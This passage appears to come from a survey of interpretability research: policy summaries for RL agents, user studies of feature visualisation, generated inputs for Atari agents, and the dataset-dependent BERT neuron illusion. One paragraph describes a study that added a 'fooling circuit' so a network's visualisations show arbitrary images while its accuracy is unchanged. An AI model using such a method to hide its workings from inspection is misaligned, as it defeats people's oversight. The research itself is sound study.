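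The 0.80 figure is partly due to how Sequeira and Gervasio defined the correct answer. The fear-water agent never died in the river, because it never entered it, so a viewer who saw it hesitate on the bank and concluded that it needed to practise crossing would count as wrong. Yet they also say that jumping onto logs was the agent's greatest difficulty. The results for the high-vision agent don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that one rule can inform and mislead at the same time.

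The best rule also depended on the agent. People who were shown infrequent situations understood the optimized agent almost perfectly and the other two very poorly. Someone choosing a rule for a new agent would already need to know what kind of agent it was, which is what the summary is supposed to reveal.

Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing one clip of each type worked badly. Participants were least confident with these summaries and misjudged how the three agents compared in their ability to reach advanced levels. Only summaries of infrequent situations led to worse answers on that question. Sequeira and Gervasio think the variety confused people. Half of the clips also showed rare situations or ones in which the agent was struggling or uncertain, which may have led viewers to underestimate it. As with HIGHLIGHTS, the summaries did not indicate how typical each clip was.

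However, showing one clip of each type did less badly in the table. Its divergence averaged 0.27 over all six columns, lower than for five of the six single rules. This method was mediocre at showing where an agent spent its time and where it died, and bad at showing which agent was most capable.

### Copying an action or inferring a goal

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) criticises research on critical states and on summaries like those for Frogger for relying solely on user studies for evaluation. One alternative is to simulate the viewer, which requires a theory of how people extrapolate. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compare two such theories in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*.

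In one theory, viewers predict by imitation, looking for the most similar state in the summary and expecting the agent to do the same thing, without considering its goal. In the other, they infer the goal from the agent's actions and then work out what an agent with that goal would do. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers rewards from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning.

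*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each step and 3 points for crossing a patch of mud. The robot therefore goes around the mud if this takes two extra steps, but not if it takes four. A viewer who infers goals and sees both cases can conclude that crossing mud is as bad for the robot as taking between two and four extra steps, and can apply this to a completely new map. A viewer who imitates the robot has to guess whether the new map is more like the one where it went around the mud or the one where it went through.

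Lage and colleagues treat the choice of examples as a teaching problem. Given a model M of the viewer, the program looks for the set T of k examples that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

Here π* is the agent's real policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that a viewer of type M would reconstruct from the examples T, and ρ measures how similar the two are. For an imitator, the program adds one state at a time, choosing the one that leaves the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states. For a viewer who infers goals, it chooses short sequences that rule out as many incorrect goals as possible. Each action rules out any goal under which a different action would have been better.

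Choosing examples for the wrong type of viewer can be costly. Lage and colleagues tested simulated viewers on two tasks. One was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent decides whether to give each of two drugs on the basis of six measurements. The other was a grid of coloured squares, in which each colour has a hidden reward. The table shows how often the simulated viewers predicted the right action in nine test states:

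| Examples chosen for | Simulated viewer | HIV task | Grid task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitates | 67% | 78% |
| Imitation | Infers goals | 33% | 22% |
| Goal inference | Imitates | 33% | 11% |
| Goal inference | Infers goals | 78% | 100% |

The researchers picked the test states partly to preserve this contrast. Over all the unseen states in the HIV task, an imitator still scored 76% with the wrong examples, compared with 89% with the right ones. In a third task, a small version of Pac-Man, viewers who inferred goals did about as well with the examples chosen for imitators as with those chosen for them.

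Lage and colleagues then gave the HIV and grid tasks to 147 people, who predicted the agent's actions in the same nine states and described how they had done it. In the HIV task, where disguised names kept people from using any medical knowledge, 78% described some form of imitation and only one person described inferring a goal. People in this task averaged 45% accuracy with examples chosen for imitators and 33% with the others, while guessing would give 25%.

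In the grid task, 27% of people described inferring a goal, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Accuracy was about the same for both types of summary, at 38% and 37%. People who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitation, but they did no better with examples chosen to suit goal inference. The mismatch that had a large effect in the simulations therefore affected people in only one of the two tasks.

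One reason may be that people use information the models ignore. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colours. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts.

A more recent study also found that people who infer goals predict better. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two simulated robots behave and asked 25 of them to explain their predictions. Fifteen mostly reasoned about costs and rewards, and they generally did better than the other ten. Only two of those ten mostly imitated. The sample is small, and the people who reasoned about rewards may simply have been better at the task.

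If viewers infer goals, a program can estimate what they expect and choose examples that differ. Lee and colleagues tested this with 216 participants. After seeing a robot go around a patch of mud, a viewer may expect it to avoid mud at any cost, so the next example might show it driving through. Accuracy was higher than with a method that ignored viewers' expectations on hard tests (44% versus 37%) but lower on easy ones (83% versus 90%), with no significant difference overall. The researchers suspect that the first few examples may have been too surprising.

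Narayan tried to correct expectations more directly, using an exercise similar to those in mathematics teaching. People saw a common wrong prediction and were asked to explain and fix it. The exercise had no significant effect on how well they predicted the robot's behaviour, either immediately or a day later, although the groups had only 12 to 14 people at the start and fewer on the second day.

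### The case for mixed summaries

Since researchers don't yet know how to predict what a viewer will infer, a more practical approach may be to avoid one-sided summaries. The Frogger results offer some support for this. As well as asking about regions, Sequeira and Gervasio asked whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help, then checked whether people had ranked the agents' abilities correctly. The table shows the divergence from the correct answers, with 0 again the best result:

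| Clips shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Best moments | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Worst moments | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Two of each | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Predictable choices | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Unpredictable choices | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two of each | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Clips of frequent situations let people judge perfectly which agents could reach advanced levels, but very poorly which ones needed help. Clips of infrequent situations had the opposite effect. People who saw a summary with two clips of each kind did well on both questions. This summary had four clips, as did those that used a single rule, so the improvement came from which clips were selected rather than how many.

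Mixing good and bad moments also helped, but showing only predictable choices worked better on both questions than mixing them with unpredictable ones. For the questions about regions, the average divergence was 0.28 for the three mixed methods and 0.36 for the six single rules. There were exceptions here too, such as the fear-water agent. People who saw only frequent situations knew where it spent its time (0.07), but adding infrequent ones made answers much worse (0.50).

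A mixed summary's main advantage is that it is less likely to fail badly, which matters to someone who doesn't know in advance what is wrong with an agent. None of the three mixed summaries had a divergence above 0.23 on the questions about overall ability, while three of the six single rules exceeded 0.5 on at least one. Sequeira and Gervasio also suggest adding figures on the agent's overall performance and a short note on what each clip is meant to show. A viewer could then see that a crash came from the agent's rarest moments, though the experiment did not test whether such notes help.

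## Image classifiers explained by the pictures that excite a unit most

The driving and Frogger experiments tested what people conclude about an agent from a few examples of its behaviour. Researchers have run similar tests for single units in image classifiers, using pictures instead of clips. These tests are easier to score, because a program can compute the unit's activation for any picture and check a person's answer against it.

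### Finding pictures in a dataset

Most of this research uses convolutional networks, in which a unit usually means a channel. A channel applies one small filter at every position in the image, which produces a grid of activations. Ranking images requires reducing each grid to one number. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used the average in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They ran the image classifier GoogLeNet on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled images. They then sorted the photographs by a channel's average activation and took examples from both ends of the list.

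A program can also rank images by the highest single activation in the grid, which may give a different order. Suppose the grid has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. A picture with one small eye might produce an activation of 20 at one position and 0 elsewhere, an average of about 0.1. A picture full of faint stripes might produce an activation of 1 everywhere. The striped picture would rank higher by average but lower by maximum.

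The maximum has the advantage of pointing to a place in the image. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) uses it to study agents that play Atari games. The program records where in the grid the highest activation occurs, then works back through the layers to find the patch of the screen that could have affected it. A viewer shown only the whole screen would have to guess which object the unit responded to.

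Even a small patch can leave some doubt, because things that occur together in the world also occur together in photographs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top images would probably all show birds, so a viewer couldn't easily tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks, claws or the sky in the background.

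### Generating a picture by gradient ascent

The alternative is to create an image that activates the unit strongly. Researchers call this activation maximisation or feature visualisation, and many of them use the method from *Feature Visualization* (2017). The program starts with random noise and searches for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation, averaged over the grid as before, R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each step, the program calculates how the total would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that increases the total. This method, called gradient ascent, is much like the one used to train a network, except that it changes the image and keeps the network's weights fixed.

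The penalty, or regularisation, is necessary because there are so many possible images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and almost every way of setting them looks like static. Without a penalty, gradient ascent tends to produce "fooling" images, which activate the unit strongly but look like nothing recognisable. One common penalty, total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth areas over static. Another technique shifts the image by a few pixels between steps, so that a pattern has to activate the unit in slightly different positions. Some programs generate several images at once and reward differences between them, in case the unit is polysemantic.

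If this works, the image for the feather unit will contain feathers and no bird. But the result also depends on what the researchers think an image should look like. Borowski and colleagues found that their generated images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did. When they stopped the process at the photographs' activation level, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful, so the recognisable images came from activations far above those that real photographs produce.

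Someone with access to a network can choose what the generated images show. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), researchers added a "fooling circuit" to a network so that the images for its units showed arbitrary patterns, such as the Mona Lisa, while its accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a generated image is weak evidence about a network if it comes from someone with a reason to hide how the network works.

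### Predicting which picture activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues tested how much either kind of picture helps people. For each unit, participants saw two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking, and had to choose the one that activated the unit strongly. In some trials they also saw reference photographs, and in others generated reference images, nine with very high activations and nine with very low ones. The remaining trials had no reference images.

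The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with this type of network, and covered 45 units. Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with generated images. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them.

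In a second experiment with 23 people, the 13 non-experts did about as well as the experts. Photographs were again more helpful, even when participants saw only one reference image.

The test images were also photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, which is reasonable. But the task doesn't test the main argument for generated images, that they isolate what causes the activation. Someone who wrongly thinks the feather unit detects beaks would still usually choose the right photograph.

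Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a plain square covering a different part, and chose the copy that still activated the unit more. The researchers had placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should expect a square over the eyes to reduce its activation more than one over the tail. Each of the five conditions had 50 participants recruited online.

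| Task | Photographs | Generated images | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, nine reference images from each end | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
| The same, with one reference image in total | 73% | 65% | Not tested |
| Choose between two covered copies | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |

Generated images had no clear advantage on the covered copies either. Mixing them with photographs, or blurring the photographs everywhere except the most important patch, gave about the same accuracy. Each kind of reference image improved accuracy by only six or seven percentage points over having none. Without reference images, people can still do better than chance by guessing that a square over the main object matters more than one over the background.

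### Extreme activations and the middle of the range

In the task with two photographs, one came from the very top of the ranking and the other from the very bottom, so a participant could answer correctly with a mistaken idea of what the unit detects. Suppose a unit responds to pointed ears and a participant thinks it responds to dogs. If the top photograph shows a husky and the bottom one shows a lake, the participant will still choose correctly. But the same belief would lead to mistakes about cats, foxes and spaniels, which may produce activations between those extremes.

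Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in their 2023 study by using less extreme photographs, from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations, while still taking the reference images from the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with generated images it fell almost to chance. An image at the 99th percentile is hardly borderline, since only 12,800 photographs in a dataset of 1.28 million, about the size of ImageNet's training set, would activate the unit more. Units that were easy to interpret in the original task didn't reliably stay easy in the harder ones.

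The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones, because the reference images would then be irrelevant. Zimmermann and colleagues argue against this because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. That makes two sharply separate groups less likely, but different kinds of image could still produce different levels of activation. The top images would then also be a poor explanation of the unit.

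### Larger and newer networks

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether larger or newer networks have units that are easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so each one might need to represent fewer unrelated things, which would make it easier to interpret. They compared nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units and kept 76,000 after quality checks.

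With photographs as reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. People did better with photographs than with generated images for every network tested with both. More confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when people saw photographs, but for at most two when they saw generated images. Differences were larger between units within a network than between networks.

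Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units this way would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. To avoid this cost, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. However, the score relies on the original task's design, which has since turned out to have another problem.

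Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. People still did better than the expected chance level, choosing correctly 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which is a newer type of network. They could eliminate the wrong photograph if it looked like the weakly activating references. Some participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues had already reported using this strategy.

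Colin and colleagues argue that this reverses a 2023 result. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32, 83% to 80%, but it is only 23 points above its new baseline, while ViT-B/32 is more than 26 points above its own. The reversal depends on subtracting the baselines, though. People achieved about 57% of the possible improvement over the baseline for both networks (23 of 40 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 of 46 for ViT-B/32). It is safer to conclude that the old scores can't support a ranking of networks this close together.

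To avoid the problem, Colin and colleagues removed the choice between two images. Participants saw a feature's top photographs, heatmaps of where it was active in them and a generated image. They then either clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The researchers used SAE features rather than single neurons. Their analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two of these were trained on labelled images, and the other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on images alone or on images with captions.

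On the clicking task, where a score of 50 is no better than choosing a spot with average activation, the larger supervised network scored 86. Two foundation models of similar size, CLIP and DINOv3, scored about 80, and the other two, SigLIP and DINOv2, scored about 71. The supervised network also did better on the descriptions. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, although it had the lowest clicking score.

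So newer networks still don't seem to be easier to interpret, and some may be harder. But the comparison may favour supervised networks, because Colin and colleagues chose features that were important for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories. They also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to performance on standard tasks, but six networks are too few to show this. The correlations with classification and segmentation were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, and none was significant. The clearest pattern was that people better understood features that were active in a small area of the image. Neither task tested whether people can tell if a feature is active in a photograph at all.

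Methods for generating images have also improved. *VITAL* (2025) generates images whose statistics are more like those of real photographs, and in a study with 58 people its images were easier to understand than those from earlier methods. One of the tasks was to judge how well an image matched photographs that activate the same unit, which favours a method designed to imitate photographs. Other recent methods search for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce a picture that strongly activates the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that a prompt can't capture everything in an image, so some information about the unit is lost.

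### Found and generated states for Atari agents

Many game-playing agents also use convolutional networks, so researchers can find or generate inputs for their units in the same way. They can also do this for a score computed from the agent's Q-values:

| What to maximise | Find an existing input | Generate an input |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of a unit in an image classifier | Top photographs | Images from gradient ascent |
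| Activation of a unit in an Atari agent | Top patches from recorded games | Screens from gradient ascent |
| Importance of a state | HIGHLIGHTS | The method of Rupprecht and colleagues |

Such and colleagues found the image patches that most excited units in Atari agents, and also generated inputs to excite those units. They released agents trained on 55 games with several learning algorithms, along with software for studying them. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the top patches for one unit all contained the submarine. To generate inputs, the program started with four frames of noise, since the agents see the four most recent frames, and usually regularised them only by shifting the image slightly.

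The generated inputs were hard to interpret without the patches. For one unit, they contained objects that blinked from frame to frame. The patches showed that the unit responded most when the submarine was blinking because it was about to run out of oxygen. For another unit, the generated input was unclear, while the patches showed the submarine close to the surface. Results also varied by algorithm. A generated input for one output of an agent trained with the Rainbow algorithm seemed to show the submarine's position and the seabed, but those for the Q-values of an agent trained with DQN, an older algorithm, showed nothing recognisable.

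Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also got fooling images from gradient ascent on the pixels, even with several kinds of regularisation. The method later failed on the game CoinRun too. So they trained a second network, a generator, on 10,000 frames from the agent's games. The generator turns a list of 100 numbers into a game screen, and the program searches over these lists instead of over pixels. A penalty keeps the lists close to those typical of real frames.

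An ordinary generator tends to leave out small details, such as the ball in Pong, because a few pixels hardly affect its training error. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's choice, and trained the generator to produce screens that the agent responds to as it does to the originals. To check the copies, they had agents play while seeing only the generator's versions of the real frames. The Pong agent scored 14, the same as with the real frames, but only −8 with copies from an ordinary generator. In Q*bert, however, the score fell from 64 with the real frames to 31 with the copies, so the copies still lacked some important details.

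The user chooses what the program maximises. One option is state importance, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips of Pac-Man. Rupprecht and colleagues use a smooth version, because gradient methods work poorly with a function that depends on only one action at a time. For Q-values q₁, q₂ and so on, the softened maximum is

M(q) = Σ qᵢ exp(βqᵢ) / Σ exp(βqᵢ)

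This average gives higher Q-values more weight and approaches the true maximum as β grows. The softened minimum is −M(−q), so the importance score is M(q) + M(−q). At the Pac-Man junction described earlier, with Q-values of 100, 850 and 900, the score is about 780 when β is 0.01, while the exact gap is 800.

This method takes its score from policy summaries and its procedure from feature visualisation. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, it can show situations that never came up in the recorded games. In a test with a driving simulator, 73% of the generated states differed noticeably from the closest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels. But some generated states may be impossible, and a single screen doesn't show what the agent would do next. Like HIGHLIGHTS, the method can also miss dangers that the agent hasn't learned about.

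Rupprecht and colleagues found a flaw in a Seaquest agent by generating states in which it gave a high value to a particular action. Many of the screens showed very little oxygen, whichever action the researchers had chosen, although going up is the only sensible move when oxygen is that low. This suggested that the agent hadn't learned to surface for air. They then watched it play and found that it died mainly from suffocation. Someone could have discovered this from the 10,000 recorded frames, but looking at a few generated screens was much quicker.

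They also trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed only when it was safe. When they generated states in which the agent expected a low future reward, these showed traffic lights and other cars, but never a car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent didn't recognise this danger, and when they moved it to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over.

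The prediction was correct, but the missing pedestrians were weaker evidence than they seem. The generator was trained on the agent's own driving, in a simulator where people didn't step in front of cars, so it may have been unable to produce a scene where someone did. In that case, the screens would have looked the same for an agent that had been trained to avoid pedestrians.

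## A BERT neuron that seems to mean something different in each dataset

Top-activating examples also depend on the data they come from. The best-known demonstration involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the model's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of questions from the website Quora mentioned song titles. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and gave their dates. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a container.

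Someone who saw only the Quora questions would probably have called this a song neuron, and nothing in the list would have made them doubt it. If they had seen only the novels, they would have been just as confident in a different description.

### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

Each layer of the standard version of BERT outputs a list of 768 numbers for every token. The "neurons" in this experiment are positions in the last layer's list. Bolukbasi and colleagues used one list per sentence, so each neuron had a single activation for each sentence. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora (collections of text) and picked the ten sentences in each corpus that activated a neuron most.

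They did the same for random directions. A neuron's activation is one number from the list, while a random direction's activation is a weighted sum of all the numbers, with weights chosen at random. There is no reason to expect such a sum to stand for anything in particular. For comparison, they also put together sets of ten random sentences. Annotators then looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

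| Sentences in the set | Sample | Sets with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 neurons | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 directions | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 sets | 14% |

Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. A neuron with the same clear meaning in all four would have had one pattern, so neuron 221 was not a rare exception.

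### Why the random directions matter most

A neuron's top sentences were almost six times as likely to show a pattern as a random set of sentences, so the annotators weren't simply imagining patterns everywhere. A study that didn't also test random directions could have concluded from this that most of BERT's neurons are interpretable.

The 82% figure undermines that conclusion. A clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is good evidence that BERT uses the neuron to represent a concept only if such patterns are less likely to appear for directions that BERT doesn't use this way. In this experiment, patterns were about as common for directions chosen at random, so finding one provides almost no evidence about whether the neuron is special.

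The samples were small, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the paper gives no confidence intervals. A rough calculation that treats the results as 25, 33 and 29 independent judgements suggests that chance can't explain the gap between 80% and 14%. But the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by about 20 percentage points either way, so neurons may have a modest advantage that the experiment didn't detect.

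The result is also consistent with BERT's activations being meaningful. A random direction overlaps a little with many other directions, some of which may represent real concepts. Its top sentences could then show whichever of these concepts is strongest in the corpus. The same could be true of neuron 221, whose pattern would then change between corpora because they contain different concepts.

The type of neuron may matter too. In a transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and most other language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues note that the residual stream has, to a first approximation, no "privileged basis", so there is little reason to expect the individual positions in its list of numbers to be meaningful. BERT's last-layer neurons are positions in a list of this kind. Other neurons, inside the layers, each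 pass through a separate nonlinear function, so the network is more likely to use them as separate units. The similar results for BERT's last-layer neurons and random directions are therefore weaker evidence about those neurons inside the layers, or about the channels of an image classifier.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues later found the same result in a newer model, Pythia-70M, even with a stricter test than looking for a pattern. Positions in the model's residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions.

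### How one direction picks out unrelated groups

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes of the illusion, two of which concern the geometry of BERT's activations. First, sentences from different corpora mostly occupy separate regions of activation space, so a neuron's top sentences in Quora and in Wikipedia come from different regions. Second, sentences close together in that space tend to be alike. If one sentence in a corpus has an extreme activation, similar sentences nearby probably do too, so the top ten will look like a coherent group.

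A made-up example with only two neurons shows how these causes combine. Each corpus contains two groups of sentences, and the random direction is 0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.8 times neuron 2:

| Corpus | Group of sentences | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | Song titles | 3 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Quora | Cooking | 1 | 9 | 7.8 |
| Wikipedia | Dated battles | 8 | 1 | 5.6 |
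| Wikipedia | Animal species | 5 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Novels | Taking out an object | −1 | −6 | −5.4 |
| Novels | Farewells | −4 | −3 | −4.8 |

The top-activating examples for neuron 1 are song titles in one corpus, battles in another and people taking out objects in a third. The random direction gives equally tidy groups, which are cooking, animal species and farewells. But the label "song titles" fails outside Quora, because neuron 1 is more active on animal species (5) than on song titles (3).

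Combining all the sentences into one large corpus wouldn't solve the problem. The top sentences for neuron 1 would then all be about battles, so the reader would have one misleading description instead of three whose conflict shows that something is wrong.

Unusual sentences add to the illusion, because a sentence far from the centre of its corpus can have extreme activations in many directions at once and so appear in the top examples of many neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the most distant 1% of Quora sentences supplied 48% of the top activations. However, the illusion remained after the researchers removed these sentences, so the outliers can't be its main cause.

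The third proposed cause is that annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns. The 14% rate for random sentences suggests that these differences have a fairly small effect on whether people see any pattern at all. They may matter more for the average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. One person might describe two lists as "songs" and "films", while another might call both "entertainment" and count one pattern.

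### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The illusion raises the question of how far a description of a neuron holds. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A global concept becomes more common as the activation rises, whatever corpus the sentences come from.
- A dataset-level concept does so in one corpus but not in others.
- A local concept appears in a small region of the space, such as the cluster that supplies the top examples, without following the activation more generally.

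Suppose someone sorts the Quora sentences into five equal groups, from those that activate a neuron least to those that activate it most, and counts how many sentences per thousand in each group contain the word "song". Counts of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 14 would suggest at least a dataset-level concept, and similar increases in the other corpora would suggest a global one. If the counts were 6, 4, 7, 5 and 6 but the top ten sentences all mentioned songs, the concept would be local. The top-activating examples from a single corpus could look the same in all three cases.

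Bolukbasi and colleagues ran a test of this kind, checking whether the frequency of a token changed monotonically with activation, meaning it only rose or only fell. Five different counts, for instance, can come in 120 orders, of which only two are monotonic, so about 1.7% of tokens would pass by chance. In any one corpus, between 23% and 30% of the relationships were monotonic, but only 1.9% were monotonic in all four corpora.

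If monotonic relationships occurred independently in each corpus, rates of 23% to 30% would lead to only about 0.3% to 0.8% passing in all four. The observed 1.9% is higher, so the test gives some evidence of global concepts, though they seem to be rare. The 1.7% chance rate applies to a single corpus, so it is not the right comparison. The test may also miss some global concepts, because the same idea can appear in different words. For example, a neuron that responded to music in every corpus might be associated with "song" on Quora and "violin" in novels.

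Dataset-level concepts were much more common, and they can be useful. A company that runs BERT only on Quora questions may not need to know how a neuron responds to novels. But a description based on one dataset can fail on other text, just as a description of an agent can fail when its environment changes.

### Checking a description on several datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend studying a neuron on several datasets before deciding what it represents. Using text like the model's training data is sensible but not enough, because BERT was trained on both Wikipedia and books, and neuron 221 seemed to mean different things in each.

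Their evidence is limited because it comes from one old model and a small number of annotations. It also uses one activation per sentence, while researchers who study newer language models usually record one for each token. A token-level list can show that a neuron responds to a particular word in a sentence, which leaves the reader fewer possible patterns to consider.

Later researchers have taken up the recommendation. In their work on evaluating neuron descriptions, Oikarinen and colleagues cite the illusion as a reason to choose the dataset carefully or to confirm a description on more than one. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that help a model predict one particular next token. It took its examples from the Pile, a large collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. The paper argues that such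 neurons are also less likely to change meaning, since each is tied to one token. But it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text, and it did not study weaker activations.

Some features do pass a check on a second dataset. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE feature in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, that seems to signal hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). Its top examples fitted the same description in both RAGTruth, a dataset for studying such errors, and the SAE's training text. When GPT-5 used the description to predict the feature's activation on 24 new RAGTruth cases, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the real values. This is encouraging, but it is one feature, and the prediction test used only RAGTruth.

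Other features don't carry over so well. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether a question can be answered. A feature's performance on one dataset was a poor guide to its performance on another. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations directly. The probes did better than SAE features on the kind of data they were trained on, but their results on other datasets also varied widely. Switching from neurons to features, or even training a classifier for the concept, therefore doesn't remove the dependence on the dataset.

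### Inputs that no corpus contains

A corpus can also lack the text that would activate a neuron most. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by adapting the gradient ascent method used for images. They chose 924 neurons at random from all 12 layers of BERT. For each one, they adjusted the list of numbers that represents a word until the neuron's activation stopped rising. They then compared the result with every word in BERT's vocabulary.

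The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the most activating real word produced only 1.3, about 3% as much. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a neuron's top word poorly describes what the neuron encodes. But the optimised inputs weren't close to any real word, so BERT would never receive them in normal use, and the 3% figure may be a poor guide to how the neuron behaves on actual text. Generated images have the same problem.

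Optimising an input for many neurons at once was more useful. With 250 to 450 of the neurons that a word activated most, the resulting input was close in meaning to real words. This fits the idea that BERT spreads a word's meaning over many neurons, which would help explain why a single neuron's top examples are so unstable.

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) generate ordinary text instead. They trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction in the original model's activations and write passages that strongly activate that direction. Anyone can check a passage by running the original model on it.

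They also tested the method on directions whose meaning was known in advance, which was impossible for neuron 221. For each of 334 concepts, they took the average activations on 48 texts that expressed the concept and subtracted the average on 48 that didn't. Another language model then saw eight passages for the resulting direction and chose the matching concept from ten options:

| Passages shown | Correct concept chosen |
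|---|---|
| Top examples from a corpus of 10 million tokens | 61.4% |
| Passages written to activate the direction | 95.8% |
| New texts known to express the concept | 99.4% |

So even when a direction had a definite meaning, the examples in the corpus that activated it most strongly suggested the wrong concept, or no concept clearly enough, almost 40% of the time. De Schamphelaere and colleagues explain that such examples may activate a direction only weakly, or may be about something else and activate it incidentally. A larger corpus would probably reduce these errors.

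Written passages are less varied than examples from a corpus, and they still show only high activations. When a language model used them to describe SAE features, its descriptions were worse than those based on corpus excerpts. Written passages are probably most useful as an additional check.

### Random directions under stricter tests

The annotators in the BERT experiment only had to find a pattern, so a coherent cluster at the top of the list was enough. Cunningham and colleagues set a harder task. GPT-4 described a direction based on five of its most activating text fragments, and GPT-3.5 used that description to predict the activations on five other highly activating fragments and five random ones. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

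On this test, SAE features scored higher than random directions in most layers of Pythia-70M, even when all the test fragments were random. The improvement was minimal in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features there may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Learned features can therefore score higher than random directions when descriptions are used to make predictions, although SAEs with largely random directions can also score well on tests of this kind.

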